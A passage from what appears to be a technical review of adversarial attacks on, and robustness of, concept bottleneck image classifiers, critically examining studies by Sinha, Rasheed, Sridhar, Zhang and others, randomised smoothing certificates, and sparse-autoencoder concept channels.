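The digit experiment also varied the number of concepts. Both CBMs were generally more accurate under attack than the standard network, but adding concepts had no consistent effect. The joint model's accuracy stayed close to the standard network's until the fourth concept was added, then jumped above the sequential model's and fluctuated. Here too, the concepts include the digit's identity, so part of the bottleneck is already a class prediction.

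### Whether the attack suited the model

PGD can miss harmful perturbations if the concept layer distorts its gradients. If the layer outputs sigmoid probabilities, a channel's slope is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at 0.999. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so small gradients don't shrink its steps. But channels with probabilities near 0 or 1 have little effect on the step's direction, even if reversing one of them would change the predicted class.

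Rasheed and colleagues do not say whether their class predictor receives probabilities or raw values, nor do they give PGD's step size or number of steps. They also report no check for weak gradients, such as running the attack for longer or trying one that uses only the model's outputs. The sequential CBM may lead at larger ε because fewer of its images lie close to a class boundary, or because PGD was less effective at finding adversarial examples for it. Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool might have helped distinguish these explanations, but the reported results for them come from adversarially trained models, so both the attack and the training changed.

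Rasheed and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the CBM's advantage. They define vulnerability as the size of the gradient of the output with respect to the image. In a CBM f(g(x)), this gradient is the product of the gradients of f and g. They expect the product to be smaller than a standard network's gradient because g discards irrelevant variation. This assumes the conclusion, since g can be arbitrarily steep in the directions that remain. Their standard network also has the same two parts, so its gradient is the same kind of product. They add that the concepts cannot contain more information about the class than the image does, but this is true of any layer in any network.

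### Why both results can hold

Suppose a wing-colour channel has a value of 0.52 and the threshold is 0.5. Lowering the value to 0.48 erases the concept, but it changes only one of the class predictor's 112 input channels, by 0.04, so the predictor's output may hardly change. Sinha and colleagues count this as a successful attack, even though it leaves robust accuracy unchanged.

The stated limits for the birds also differ by a factor of 40, from 0.005 to 0.2. Even if the erasure attack moved pixels by no more than 0.1, as its published step size implies, it could change them 20 times as much as the strongest attack for which Rasheed and colleagues give a margin on birds. Sinha and colleagues do not report how often a free attack of that size would have changed the class, and Rasheed and colleagues do not report what happened to the concepts in their experiments.

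### Changing the class but not the concepts

An attacker can also change the predicted class while keeping every concept on the same side of its threshold, as Opsahl and Antun (2024) did in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models*. A user who inspects the concepts after this attack sees the same explanation as before, but for a different species.

Their method adds a check to each PGD step. It lists the concepts whose raw values are close to the threshold and finds the pixels whose planned change would push one of these concepts across it. It then cancels or reverses the change to those pixels. The attack succeeds if the class changes first and fails as soon as any concept does.

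On CUB, the attack changed the class without changing any concept on 57.4% of the test photographs that the CBM had classified correctly, compared with 16.2% for plain PGD. The best settings used at most 300 steps of 0.000075, so no pixel's brightness changed by more than about six levels. On ConceptShapes, Opsahl and Antun's own collection of drawings of geometric figures, the attack succeeded on 35.5% of images with five concepts and 26.6% with nine, compared with 31.4% and 22.5% for PGD.

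The concept predictions on CUB were poor even before the attack. In about half of the photographs, at least 15 of the 112 predictions were wrong, so the attack often preserved a mistaken explanation. On ConceptShapes the model learned its concepts, but the attack still succeeded on at least a quarter of the images.

These attacks exploit leakage. In the earlier example of two species with black wings, an attacker who moves the wing value from 0.81 to 0.89 changes the predicted species but not the predicted concept. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would make this impossible, because the class predictor would receive the same input before and after the attack. Opsahl and Antun found that rounding substantially lowered the CBM's ordinary accuracy. Rounding would also mask gradients, as the argmax step in Semantic Bottlenecks does.

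### The smallest concept change that flips a class

For a linear class predictor, one can calculate exactly how far the concept values must move to change the class. Let class i have the score wᵢ·c + bᵢ, where c holds the concept values, wᵢ the weights for the class and bᵢ a constant. The margin of the predicted class y over a rival t is

m = (w_y − w_t)·c + b_y − b_t.

A change δ in the concept values lowers this margin by (w_t − w_y)·δ. The reduction is at most ‖w_t − w_y‖ ‖δ‖, and it reaches that maximum when δ points in the direction of w_t − w_y. The shortest change that closes the margin therefore has length

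‖δ‖ = m / ‖w_t − w_y‖.

With a margin of 0.6 and a weight difference of norm 1.2, the length is 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5. If the model has two channels and the weight difference is (0.72, 0.96), the attacker raises the concept values by 0.3 and 0.4. This lowers the margin by 0.72 × 0.3 + 0.96 × 0.4 = 0.6, which produces a tie, and moving any further in the same direction changes the class. With more than two classes, the nearest boundary is with the rival class that has the smallest such length.

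An attacker can change the class by shifting many channels slightly, and few of them need to cross a concept threshold. If the weight difference is spread evenly over k channels, each has to move by 0.5/√k, which is 0.22 with five channels but only 0.047 with 112. This may help explain why Opsahl and Antun's method outperformed plain PGD by so much more on CUB than on ConceptShapes.

### From concept values to pixels

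An attacker who can change only the image must change the concept values through the concept predictor g. If g is L-Lipschitz, changing the image by a distance ‖δₓ‖ moves the concept values by at most L‖δₓ‖. The attacker needs to move them by at least 0.5, so the image must change by at least 0.5/L, which is 0.05 when L = 10.

This is a lower bound, and the smallest perturbation may be far larger. L describes the steepest response of g to any change in any image, which may not move the concepts towards the class boundary. Suppose model A has a bound of 0.05 and fails at a perturbation of 0.05, while model B has a bound of 0.01 but fails only at 0.3. Ranking the models by their bounds would put A first, although B withstands perturbations six times as large.

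Distances between concept values are an even poorer basis for comparison. If we multiply every raw value of g by ten and divide every weight in the class predictor by ten, all class scores stay the same. The distance to the boundary grows from 0.5 to 5, but L also grows tenfold, so the image bound, which was 0.5/L before the rescaling, does not change. The model looks ten times as robust in concept space but responds to every image exactly as before. Limiting the concept values to between 0 and 1 prevents this rescaling, but robustness to image changes still depends on how steeply g responds to the image.

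### A defence with impossible distances

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, uses the margin formula as a training target. The defence, called SPECTRA, adds the term −log(1 + ‖δ‖²) to the loss, where δ is the smallest concept change that flips the class. A larger distance lowers the loss. Sridhar trained a ResNet-18 on 15 of the 200 CUB species with 312 concepts. According to the abstract, the defence raises the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The results for different strengths of the added term are as follows:

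| Strength | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236.07 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49,129,937 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The abstract combines results from two different models. The distance above 4,200 comes from a model that is 10.6 points less accurate than the original. The recommended setting, 0.083, lowers accuracy by 2 points and has a reported distance of 14.30.

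A distance of 4,200 is also geometrically impossible. Each concept value lies between 0 and 1, so two sets of 312 values can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the model predicts at least two classes, every image's concept values lie within 17.7 of a point with a different class, so the nearest boundary is also within 17.7.

Even 14.30 is too large to be an average distance. For any two images with different predicted classes, the straight line between their concept values crosses a class boundary, so their distances to the nearest boundary add up to at most 17.7. At 70.2% accuracy on about equally common species, no species can account for half of the predictions, even if every wrong prediction is for the same one. The images can therefore be divided into pairs with different predicted classes, so the average distance is at most 8.8.

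Sridhar calls the column a relative perturbation norm but does not say what the norm is relative to, so it is unclear what the column measures. Sridhar evidently treats the figures as distances, because the paper defines its attackability score as the reciprocal of the smallest distance, and that score closely matches the reciprocal of the column's figure (1/14.30 is 0.070, as reported).

The formula can give very large values when two classes have almost the same weights. With a margin of 1 and a weight difference of norm 0.0002, it gives 5,000. But then no change within the allowed range of concept values can alter the margin by more than 0.0002 × 17.7, or about 0.004. The concepts barely affect the choice between the two classes, and the rival class can't overtake the predicted one. The formula also gives a positive length for an image that the model already misclassifies, so training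 could lower the loss by making the model more confident in some of its errors. Either effect would be consistent with the fall in accuracy to 46%, though Sridhar's results don't show whether either occurred.

The published training procedure computes the added term from the true concept labels rather than the model's predictions, so the term adjusts only the weights and constants of the class predictor. The concept predictor, which any attack on the image must pass through, is not directly trained to resist perturbations.

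The paper shows only two examples of attacks on pixels. In one, PGD with ε = 0.1 on the tail of a black-footed albatross makes the original model predict a least auklet. In the other, random noise of up to 0.4 on the breast of a sooty albatross makes it predict a Laysan albatross. The defended model keeps its prediction in both cases. Sridhar does not report robust accuracy over a set of images, so it is unclear how typical these two results are.

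### Why the transfer theorem fails

To connect concept distances with pixels, Sridhar proves the lower bound from the Lipschitz constant and then states a stronger theorem without proof. It holds that a larger concept change always requires a larger image change, if the concept predictor is locally invertible. For two concept changes, the smaller with length d₁ and the larger with length d₂, the smallest image changes r₁ and r₂ that produce them should satisfy

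r₂ − r₁ ≥ (d₂ − d₁)/L.

A predictor with two pixels and two concepts refutes this. Let h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 10x₂), which is invertible and has L = 10. To produce the concept change (1, 0), of length 1, the attacker must change the first pixel by 1. To produce (0, 2), of length 2, the attacker only needs to change the second pixel by 0.2, a fifth as much. The theorem requires r₂ − r₁ to be at least 0.1, but it is −0.8.

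The proven bound holds in the example, since 1 is more than 1/10 and 0.2 equals 2/10. But Sridhar uses the theorem to claim that a defence in concept space necessarily makes attacks on pixels harder. A defence could move the nearest boundary from (1, 0) to (0, 2), doubling the concept distance but making the model five times easier to attack through its pixels.

### Later work on attacks

*Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes attacks that tamper with the model or its training instead of with a single image. The main targets are prototype networks, which explain a prediction by showing which stored pieces of training images the input resembles. Baniecki and Biecek replaced these pieces with parts of cars, and the network still classified birds with 85% accuracy. A CBM has no stored images to replace, because its channels get their meaning from concept labels. The two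 researchers also planted backdoors, which make a model misclassify any image containing a hidden trigger, and made the displayed explanation conceal the trigger.

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, propose a broader definition of a successful attack. Current attacks try to change the predicted class, for example so that a network no longer recognises a stop sign. Dankworth and Schwalbe would also search for perturbations that make a network violate logical properties stated in terms of concepts. A bird model might, for example, predict that a wing is both entirely black and entirely white. Sinha and colleagues' attacks can produce such combinations, but their success rates count only how many concepts changed.

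*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) separates attacks on the image from attacks on the concept values, and rates the latter as even more of a vulnerability. This ranking depends on the attacker's access, since someone who can edit concept values directly, perhaps through the interface for concept interventions, doesn't need to fool the concept predictor. None of the architectures the survey lists as proposed improvements on the original CBM meets all six of its criteria, which include robustness to perturbations of the image or the concepts. In a matched comparison from September 2026, Zhang and colleagues found the CBM more robust than a standard classifier to attacks on the hidden code of an image generator, but less robust to attacks on the concepts.

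## A matched comparison of standard and concept-based classifiers

The attack studies by Sinha and colleagues and by Rasheed and colleagues are hard to compare because they differ in the size of the attack and in what counts as a failure. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that keeps more conditions constant. They built a standard classifier and a concept bottleneck on the same backbone, then tested both on the same computer-generated images, which they disturbed in two ways.

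### One image generator and two classifiers

Both classifiers use a ResNet-50 backbone. The standard one predicts the class directly from the backbone's features, and the other is a post-hoc CBM built on the frozen backbone. Post-hoc CBMs lose little accuracy on ordinary bird photographs. With a smaller backbone, Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured 58.8% accuracy on CUB for a post-hoc CBM and 61.2% for the original network.

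The images come from two generators, networks that turn a list of random numbers (the latent code z) into a picture. One produces CUB birds, and the other produces images for RIVAL-10, a dataset of about 26,000 photographs in ten everyday classes with 18 labelled attributes.

Each generator has a concept layer of its own, following a design that Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, introduced. The generator's first part, g₁, turns z into intermediate features. An encoder E converts these into a concept vector with two numbers per concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". A decoder D converts the vector back into features, and the generator's second part, g₂, draws the image:

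image = g₂(D(E(g₁(z)))).

This setup allows two kinds of disturbance. A latent-space disturbance adds a random change of length at most ε to z and can alter anything in the picture. A concept-space disturbance picks τ concepts at random and swaps each one's two numbers before the decoder runs. The CUB generator has 15 concepts and the RIVAL-10 generator 18.

Both disturbances take place before the image is made. Flipping "black wings" changes the image that both classifiers receive, and the CBM's wing channel changes only if the backbone responds differently to the new image. This concept flip differs from a concept intervention, in which a user overwrites the channel directly.

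Zhang and colleagues kept only generated images that both classifiers assigned to the same class, and used that class as the reference label. Both models therefore start with a perfect score. The shared label can be wrong, so the experiment measures whether predictions stay the same, not whether they are correct. The filter also removes every image on which the models already disagree, and a bottleneck may matter most for those images.

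### What a concept flip does to the picture

Swapping values in the concept vector does not guarantee the intended change in the image. Kulkarni and colleagues tested this by starting from images without a given concept, swapping the concept's two numbers and running a separate classifier on the new image. With a generator of the same family on CUB, the intended concept appeared in only 10.52% of cases. A slower method that searches for a small change to the generator's features raised this to 65.11%. Zhang and colleagues used the direct swap but do not report a success rate. Theirs may differ because they trained their own concept layer on a different list of concepts.

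Their count of changed concepts doesn't measure how the finished image changed, because it is computed from the concept vector. After five swaps the count is always five, whatever the image looks like. A swap can also change things it was not meant to change. Kulkarni and colleagues give the example of a face that starts to smile but also gets a different hair colour, which their success rate would not detect.

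The experiment counts every change of prediction as instability, even when a perfect flip could make the change correct. If a bird's wings turn from black to white, for example, it may now look like another species, and a good classifier should change its answer. This problem matters less for very small disturbances than for five or ten flips out of 15.

### How often the predictions change

The prediction flip rate is the share of disturbed images whose predicted class differs from the original one. The table gives the rates for CUB and, for latent noise, the average number of the generator's 15 concepts that changed.

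| Disturbance | Concepts changed | Standard | CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, ε = 0.05 | 0.40 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent, ε = 0.1 | 0.79 | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Latent, ε = 0.3 | 2.14 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Latent, ε = 0.5 | 3.15 | 86.3% | 87.8% |
| Latent, ε = 0.8 | 4.10 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept flipped | 1 | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 2 concepts flipped | 2 | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 5 | 77.7% | 80.1% |
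| 10 concepts flipped | 10 | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The CBM changes its prediction more often than the standard classifier in every row, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, but both models are very unstable. A single flip changes more than 40% of predictions even though the success rate is only 10.52%, so the swaps probably alter other parts of the picture as well.

On RIVAL-10, latent noise of up to 0.5 changed no predictions in either model, and flipping ten of the 18 concepts changed about 6% of each model's predictions. The ten classes are so easy to tell apart that this test cannot distinguish the two models.

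Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the CBM's concept values move when the image changes. This distance tracked the flip rate better than the number of changed concepts did. For example, latent noise of 0.5 changed only about three concepts, but it moved the CBM's values further and changed more predictions than flipping five concepts did. They conclude that instability in the CBM's concept layer better explains the prediction flips. But the standard classifier has no concept layer and its flip rate follows the same pattern, so the distance may simply reflect how much the image has changed.

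### One significant difference out of nine

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the gaps on CUB could be due to chance by repeating each measurement on five random subsets of 200 images and applying a paired t-test. All nine p-values were below 0.05. Because running nine tests raises the chance of a false positive, they then applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by nine, the next by eight and so on. Only the five-concept flip remained significant, with a corrected p-value of 0.032. The other eight were between 0.073 and 0.098.

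Even that result is less secure than it looks, because the subsets may overlap. The paper's description of its computing requirements suggests a pool of about 400 images, in which case two subsets would share 100 images on average. The test measures how much the result varies between random halves of this pool, but not how much it would vary with a new pool. If the gap has variance s² across images, the average over five subsets has variance s²/2,000 around the pool's average. The pool's average has variance s²/400, five times as much. The true standard error would then be √6, or about 2.4, times the one in the test. The five-concept gap would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero instead of 6.2, and it would no longer be significant after the correction.

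All nine gaps are in the same direction, but they are not independent confirmations because they come from one pair of trained models and largely the same images.

### Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Flip rates cover only random disturbances. To obtain a guarantee against every disturbance up to a certain size, Zhang and colleagues used randomised smoothing, as described in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). This method replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common class.

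Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. The smoothed prediction then cannot change under any disturbance shorter than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is the certified radius. Suppose σ is 0.10, the top class has a probability of 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05. Then Φ⁻¹(0.90) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.05) about −1.64, so R = 0.05 × 2.93, or about 0.146.

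The guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, and the original may still fail at a much smaller distance. This experiment adds the noise to the latent code, as *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) does, so a radius of 0.146 is a distance between latent codes and does not convert to brightness levels per pixel.

The next table gives the results on CUB. Smoothed accuracy is the share of images whose smoothed prediction matches the reference label, and the radius is an average over those images. The classifier abstains if no class clearly leads among its predictions for the 1,000 noisy copies, and an abstention counts as an error.

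| σ | Smoothed accuracy, standard | Smoothed accuracy, CBM | Radius, standard | Radius, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 97.4% | 0.0228 | 0.0215 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 84.9% | 0.0747 | 0.0672 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 0.1034 | 0.0918 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 57.1% | 0.1263 | 0.1183 |

The standard classifier has a larger average radius at every noise level and higher accuracy at all but the smallest. The radii are averaged only over correct predictions, which could have favoured a model that classifies only its easiest images correctly. At the three higher noise levels, the CBM classifies fewer images correctly than the standard classifier, but its average radius is still smaller.

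On RIVAL-10, the two models have almost identical radii, about 2.46σ for every σ. Both reached a ceiling that Cohen and colleagues explain. Even if all 1,000 copies receive the same class, that is not enough to prove that the class has a probability of exactly 1, so the largest radius that can be certified is about 2.5σ. The equal radii therefore do not show that the models are equally robust.

### Certificates for concept flips

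For concept space, Zhang and colleagues adapt a certificate for discrete changes from *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019). The noise now flips each of the generator's concepts independently with probability ρ, and the radius is the number of additional flips that cannot change the smoothed prediction.

Suppose ρ is 0.1 and an attacker flips one concept. Before the attack, the noise left this concept in its original state 90% of the time. Afterwards, it returns the concept to that state only 10% of the time. In the worst case, the classifier predicts the top class mainly when the concept is in its original state. If the top class starts with a probability of 0.95, those cases contribute 0.90, which falls to 0.10 after the attack. The other cases contribute 0.05, which rises ninefold to 0.45. The top class still wins,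 with a probability of 0.55. If a single rival receives all the other predictions, the top class must start above 0.944 to remain the most likely prediction after one flip.

Predictions on CUB are far less stable, and one flip changes more than 40% of them. The average certified radius was at most 0.009 flips for the standard classifier and 0.002 for the CBM. Almost no image had a guarantee against even one flip, so the certificates don't show which model is better. On RIVAL-10, both radii were exactly 1 at ρ = 0.05, again the most that 1,000 samples can certify. At ρ = 0.20, they were 3.000 for the standard classifier and 3.084 for the CBM.

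### Attacks through the generator

The CBM's advantage on CUB is clearest under adversarial attack. Zhang and colleagues used APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and backpropagated gradients through the classifier into the generator. The attack changes either the latent code or the generator's concept vector. The table gives the share of images on which the prediction survived.

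| Attack | Standard | CBM | Smoothed standard | Smoothed CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, size 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47% |
| Latent, size 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% | 16.5% | 33.5% |
| Concept, size 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% | 80.5% | 71% |
| Concept, size 0.03 | 44% | 41% | 58.5% | 55.5% |

The CBM is more robust than the standard classifier to latent-space attacks, by 8 and 15.5 points, but less robust to concept-space attacks, by 11.5 and 3 points. The results come in half-point steps, which suggests that each test used 200 images. If so, the 3-point gap amounts to only six images. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs of the attacks.

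The CBM can have an advantage under latent-space attack even though its flip rate was slightly worse under latent noise. Random noise measures how much of the space around an image leads to another class, while an attack searches for the worst direction. A model can have more of this space around its images and still be harder to push into it. Alternatively, the advantage may arise because APGD worked less well on the CBM. A linear concept projection shouldn't block gradients as an argmax step does, but only a second type of attack could rule this out.

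The certificates are also consistent with the attack results. The smoothed CBM had smaller certified radii in latent space than the smoothed standard classifier but survived more attacks there. No attack can succeed within a certified radius, but an attack beyond it may succeed or fail. Cohen and colleagues prove only that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

### Similar classes

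The ten original classes were too easy to show differences between the models, so Zhang and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding ImageNet classes. They used a language model to pick classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten, and measured similarity by the distance between the classes' ResNet-50 features. They kept the same 18 concepts.

Adding similar classes made both models far less stable. Under latent noise of 0.5, the standard classifier changed 9.91% of its predictions with ten similar classes added, but only 0.59% with ten dissimilar ones. Similar classes also gave the CBM an advantage. With five similar classes, flipping five concepts changed 13.76% of the standard classifier's predictions and 10.48% of the CBM's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes resemble each other, if the concepts are well chosen.

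Their own test on a second backbone, DenseNet-161, does not support this. The table compares flip rates on the two backbones after adding ten similar classes.

| Latent noise | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, CBM | DenseNet-161, standard | DenseNet-161, CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.3 | 8.01% | 6.10% | 6.68% | 9.95% |
| ε = 0.5 | 9.91% | 7.37% | 9.07% | 12.24% |

On DenseNet-161, the CBM changed its prediction more often than the standard classifier at all five levels of latent noise and all five numbers of concept flips. The gap was largest at ten flips, where the CBM changed 22.17% of its predictions and the standard classifier changed 14.14%. The results on CUB also count against the conclusion, because many of its species are hard to tell apart and the ResNet-50 CBM was less stable there than the standard classifier. The CBM had an advantage on similar classes only on RIVAL-10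 with a ResNet-50, so the choice of backbone seems to matter at least as much as class similarity.

### More concepts

The last tests varied the number of concepts on the original ten classes, with a language model supplying up to 18 additional concepts. Latent noise again changed almost nothing, so only the concept flips are informative. The table shows flip rates when ten concepts change.

| Concepts | Standard | CBM |
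|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The CBM is 0.13 points more stable with 27 concepts and 0.46 points less stable with 36. The first gap is much smaller than the variation between subsets, which is nearly a full point. The second is more than twice that variation, but the published significance tests cover only the main CUB comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the CBM makes little use of some of the 27 concepts, so flipping them does no harm, and that the 36 concepts overlap in ways that make its concept layer less stable.

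A simpler explanation is that a new concept list changes the disturbance itself, because the list also determines the generator's concept layer. The standard classifier uses no concepts, yet its flip rate rises from 5.79% to 9.42% and then falls to 2.65%, a far larger change than any gap between the two models. Flipping ten concepts changes more than half of a list of 18 but little more than a quarter of a list of 36, and the swaps may alter the picture in different ways. A fair test of the CBM's vocabulary would keep the generator's concepts fixed and change only the classifier's.

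The DenseNet-161 results show how much this can matter. With ten dissimilar classes added and 18 concepts, ten flips changed 35.51% of the standard classifier's predictions and 38.38% of the CBM's. With 27 concepts, the figures were 14.24% and 10.30%. The CBM went from less stable than the standard classifier to more stable, but the disturbance also became much milder for both models.

### A classifier based on image parts

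Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a prototype network with no concept layer. They did not have to match prototypes to concepts, because all the disturbances happen in the generator. The test's main contribution is to show that researchers can use the same procedure on classifiers with very different internal structures.

PixPNet changed its prediction more often than the ResNet in all four settings. Under latent noise with a σ of 0.10, for example, it did so 44.03% of the time, against 39.21% for the ResNet. After smoothing at the same noise level, PixPNet matched the reference label slightly more often than the ResNet (82.9% against 81.7%) but had a much smaller certified radius (0.068 against 0.103), so smoothed accuracy and radius can rank two models differently.

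PixPNet is less closely matched to the ResNet than the CBM is. It has its own architecture, and it was tested on the images where it agrees with the ResNet. The ResNet's smoothing figures are the same as in the CBM experiment, so they evidently come from a different set of images than PixPNet's. PixPNet's higher flip rates could be due to its prototypes, its architecture or the selection of images.

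### Whether the bottleneck moves sensitivity

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a concept bottleneck redistributes sensitivity instead of removing it. If so, the CBM should be less sensitive than the standard classifier in one space and more sensitive in the other. The attacks on CUB show this pattern, but most of the other results don't. Under random disturbances on CUB, the CBM was slightly worse in both spaces. When similar classes were added to RIVAL-10, the CBM was better in both spaces on a ResNet-50 and worse in both on a DenseNet-161. These results fit the weaker conclusion that the bottleneck has no consistent effect on stability.

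The experiment also does not establish Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the concept-space attacks, which is that the bottleneck gives an attacker a new interface. Their attacker changes the generator's concept vector, not the CBM's channels, so both classifiers just receive a different picture. The CBM responds more strongly to the changes that the attack makes, but if those changes really alter the bird's attributes, this is partly what a concept-based model is supposed to do.

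A more direct test would check whether the CBM's own channels detect a changed attribute. *SUB*, a benchmark of 38,400 synthetic bird images, is built for this purpose. Each image shows one of 33 CUB species with a single attribute replaced, such as the wing colour or belly pattern. CBMs struggled to identify the correct concept values on these images, so a prediction that stays the same after a concept flip may mean only that the model did not detect the change.

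The experiment also lacks a control for the meaning of the channels. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that random projections, like the nonsense concepts in Tapli and colleagues' check, can give a post-hoc CBM competitive accuracy. Their argument is simplest if the backbone's features a vary in only m independent directions, so that a = Uz for a matrix U with m columns. A random matrix P with at least m rows turns them into meaningless "concepts" c = Pa. The class predictor can then recover the features exactly as

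a = U(PU)†c,

where † marks the pseudoinverse, and classify them as the original model would. A third classifier with the same number of random channels would show whether the differences that Zhang and colleagues found come from the concepts or from any projection of this width.

Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that concept directions learned on one set of images may not detect the same concepts in another, even if the concepts mean the same thing in both. They estimate this risk by training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily it does so, the less reliable the concept values are likely to be. In the generator experiment, the two sets would be real photographs and generated images. If they differ noticeably, some of the CBM's instability could come from poor concept predictions on generated images and would not appear on real ones.

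Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real images may give different results, that they tested only post-hoc models on frozen backbones, and that their experiments do not replace standard attacks on pixels. Sinha's and Rasheed's teams attacked pixels and used CBMs that learned their concepts during training, so the new experiment does not repeat either study under matched conditions.

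## Reusing a bottleneck on a new dataset

Researchers use the word "transfer" for three different tests:

- Fixed-channel reuse keeps the concept channels exactly as they are and trains only a new final layer on the new dataset.
- Method reuse applies the same recipe to the new dataset but chooses or fits new concepts for it.
- Few-shot learning gives the model only a few labelled images per class, sometimes just one, and measures the accuracy it reaches.

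Reusing a bottleneck on a new dataset tests whether its channels generalise to new classes only if the channels stay fixed. If the concepts change with the dataset, a good score shows that the method works on both datasets, but the old channels could still be useless on the new one. For example, Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024) say in *InfoDisent* that their method generalises explanations based on image parts to ImageNet. The method learns a new rotation of the backbone's channels and a new final layer for each dataset, so no concept channel carries over. A few-shot score also depends on everything the model had before it received the labelled images, including any text about the classes.

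### How a sparse autoencoder finds concepts

Fixed-channel reuse needs concepts that don't depend on one task. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply them. It is a small network that describes each feature vector with a long list of channels, only a few of which are active at once. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, use the form

z = ReLU(W_E a),  â = W_D z.

Here a holds the backbone's features, z holds the concept values and â is the reconstruction of a. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_D is a dictionary vector, the pattern of features that one channel contributes to the reconstruction. Training minimises

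‖â − a‖² + λ ‖z‖₁,

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the concept values and λ sets how strongly the training favours sparse descriptions. Suppose a feature vector of length 1 points along one dictionary vector. The SAE can reconstruct it with that channel at a value of 1, or with two channels whose vectors lie 45° to either side, each at 0.71. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is 1 for the single channel and 1.41 for the pair, so training prefers the single channel.

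Rao and colleagues built a bottleneck without concept labels by training SAEs on CLIP features of CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. For CLIP's ResNet-50 backbone, the SAE turns 1,024 features into 8,192 channels. They named each channel by comparing its dictionary vector with CLIP's text embeddings of 20,000 common English words and choosing the closest word. They then froze the channels and trained a linear layer on the new dataset. In one of their examples, the channels "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the prediction "ball pit".

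### One set of channels on four datasets

The table compares the frozen channels with a linear probe on the same backbone's features. Places365 contains scenes, and the other three datasets mainly contain objects and animals.

| Dataset | ResNet-50, probe | ResNet-50, SAE channels | ViT-B/16, probe | ViT-B/16, SAE channels | ViT-L/14, probe | ViT-L/14, SAE channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
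| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 83.6% |
| Places365 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 83.1% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 86.0% |

The channels lose at most 2.8 points, and nothing on Places365. Rao and colleagues suggest that the channels work well on scenes because scenes contain many whole objects, and the CC3M images cover whole objects better than details such as animal body parts.

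They also measured how much accuracy is lost by using the same set of channels for every dataset. Picking the best of several SAEs separately for each dataset raised accuracy by at most 1.7 points and lowered it slightly in two cases. However, Rao and colleagues selected the shared ResNet-50 SAE by how well CLIP could classify ImageNet from its reconstructions, so it was not entirely independent of the target tasks. The probe results on ImageNet and the CIFAR datasets also come from other publications, so small differences in training could account for part of the gaps.

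### Why such a wide layer keeps its accuracy

With eight times as many channels as features, this layer is not a bottleneck in terms of channel count. Its training objective also makes high accuracy likely on any dataset. If the reconstruction were perfect, then a = W_D z, and a linear probe U on the features would give

Ua = (U W_D) z.

The matrix U W_D is a linear layer on the concept values and makes exactly the same predictions, so every linear probe would have an equally accurate counterpart on the SAE channels, whatever the channels mean. Real reconstructions contain errors, which may explain some of the small losses in the table.

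Even untrained channels could do this. For any random vector w,

ReLU(w·a) − ReLU(−w·a) = w·a.

A layer of 2,048 random channels, made from 1,024 independent random vectors and their negatives, is enough to recover all 1,024 features. Rao and colleagues did not test such a layer, so we can't tell from their accuracies whether meaningful channels transfer better than meaningless ones.

Their evidence on sparsity is more informative. They counted how many concepts it takes to reach 90% of the winning class's score, and found models that needed very few and were only slightly less accurate. If the channels were random, each decision would probably need many more of them, because the information about any one class would be spread across them.

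### Whether the names hold on new images

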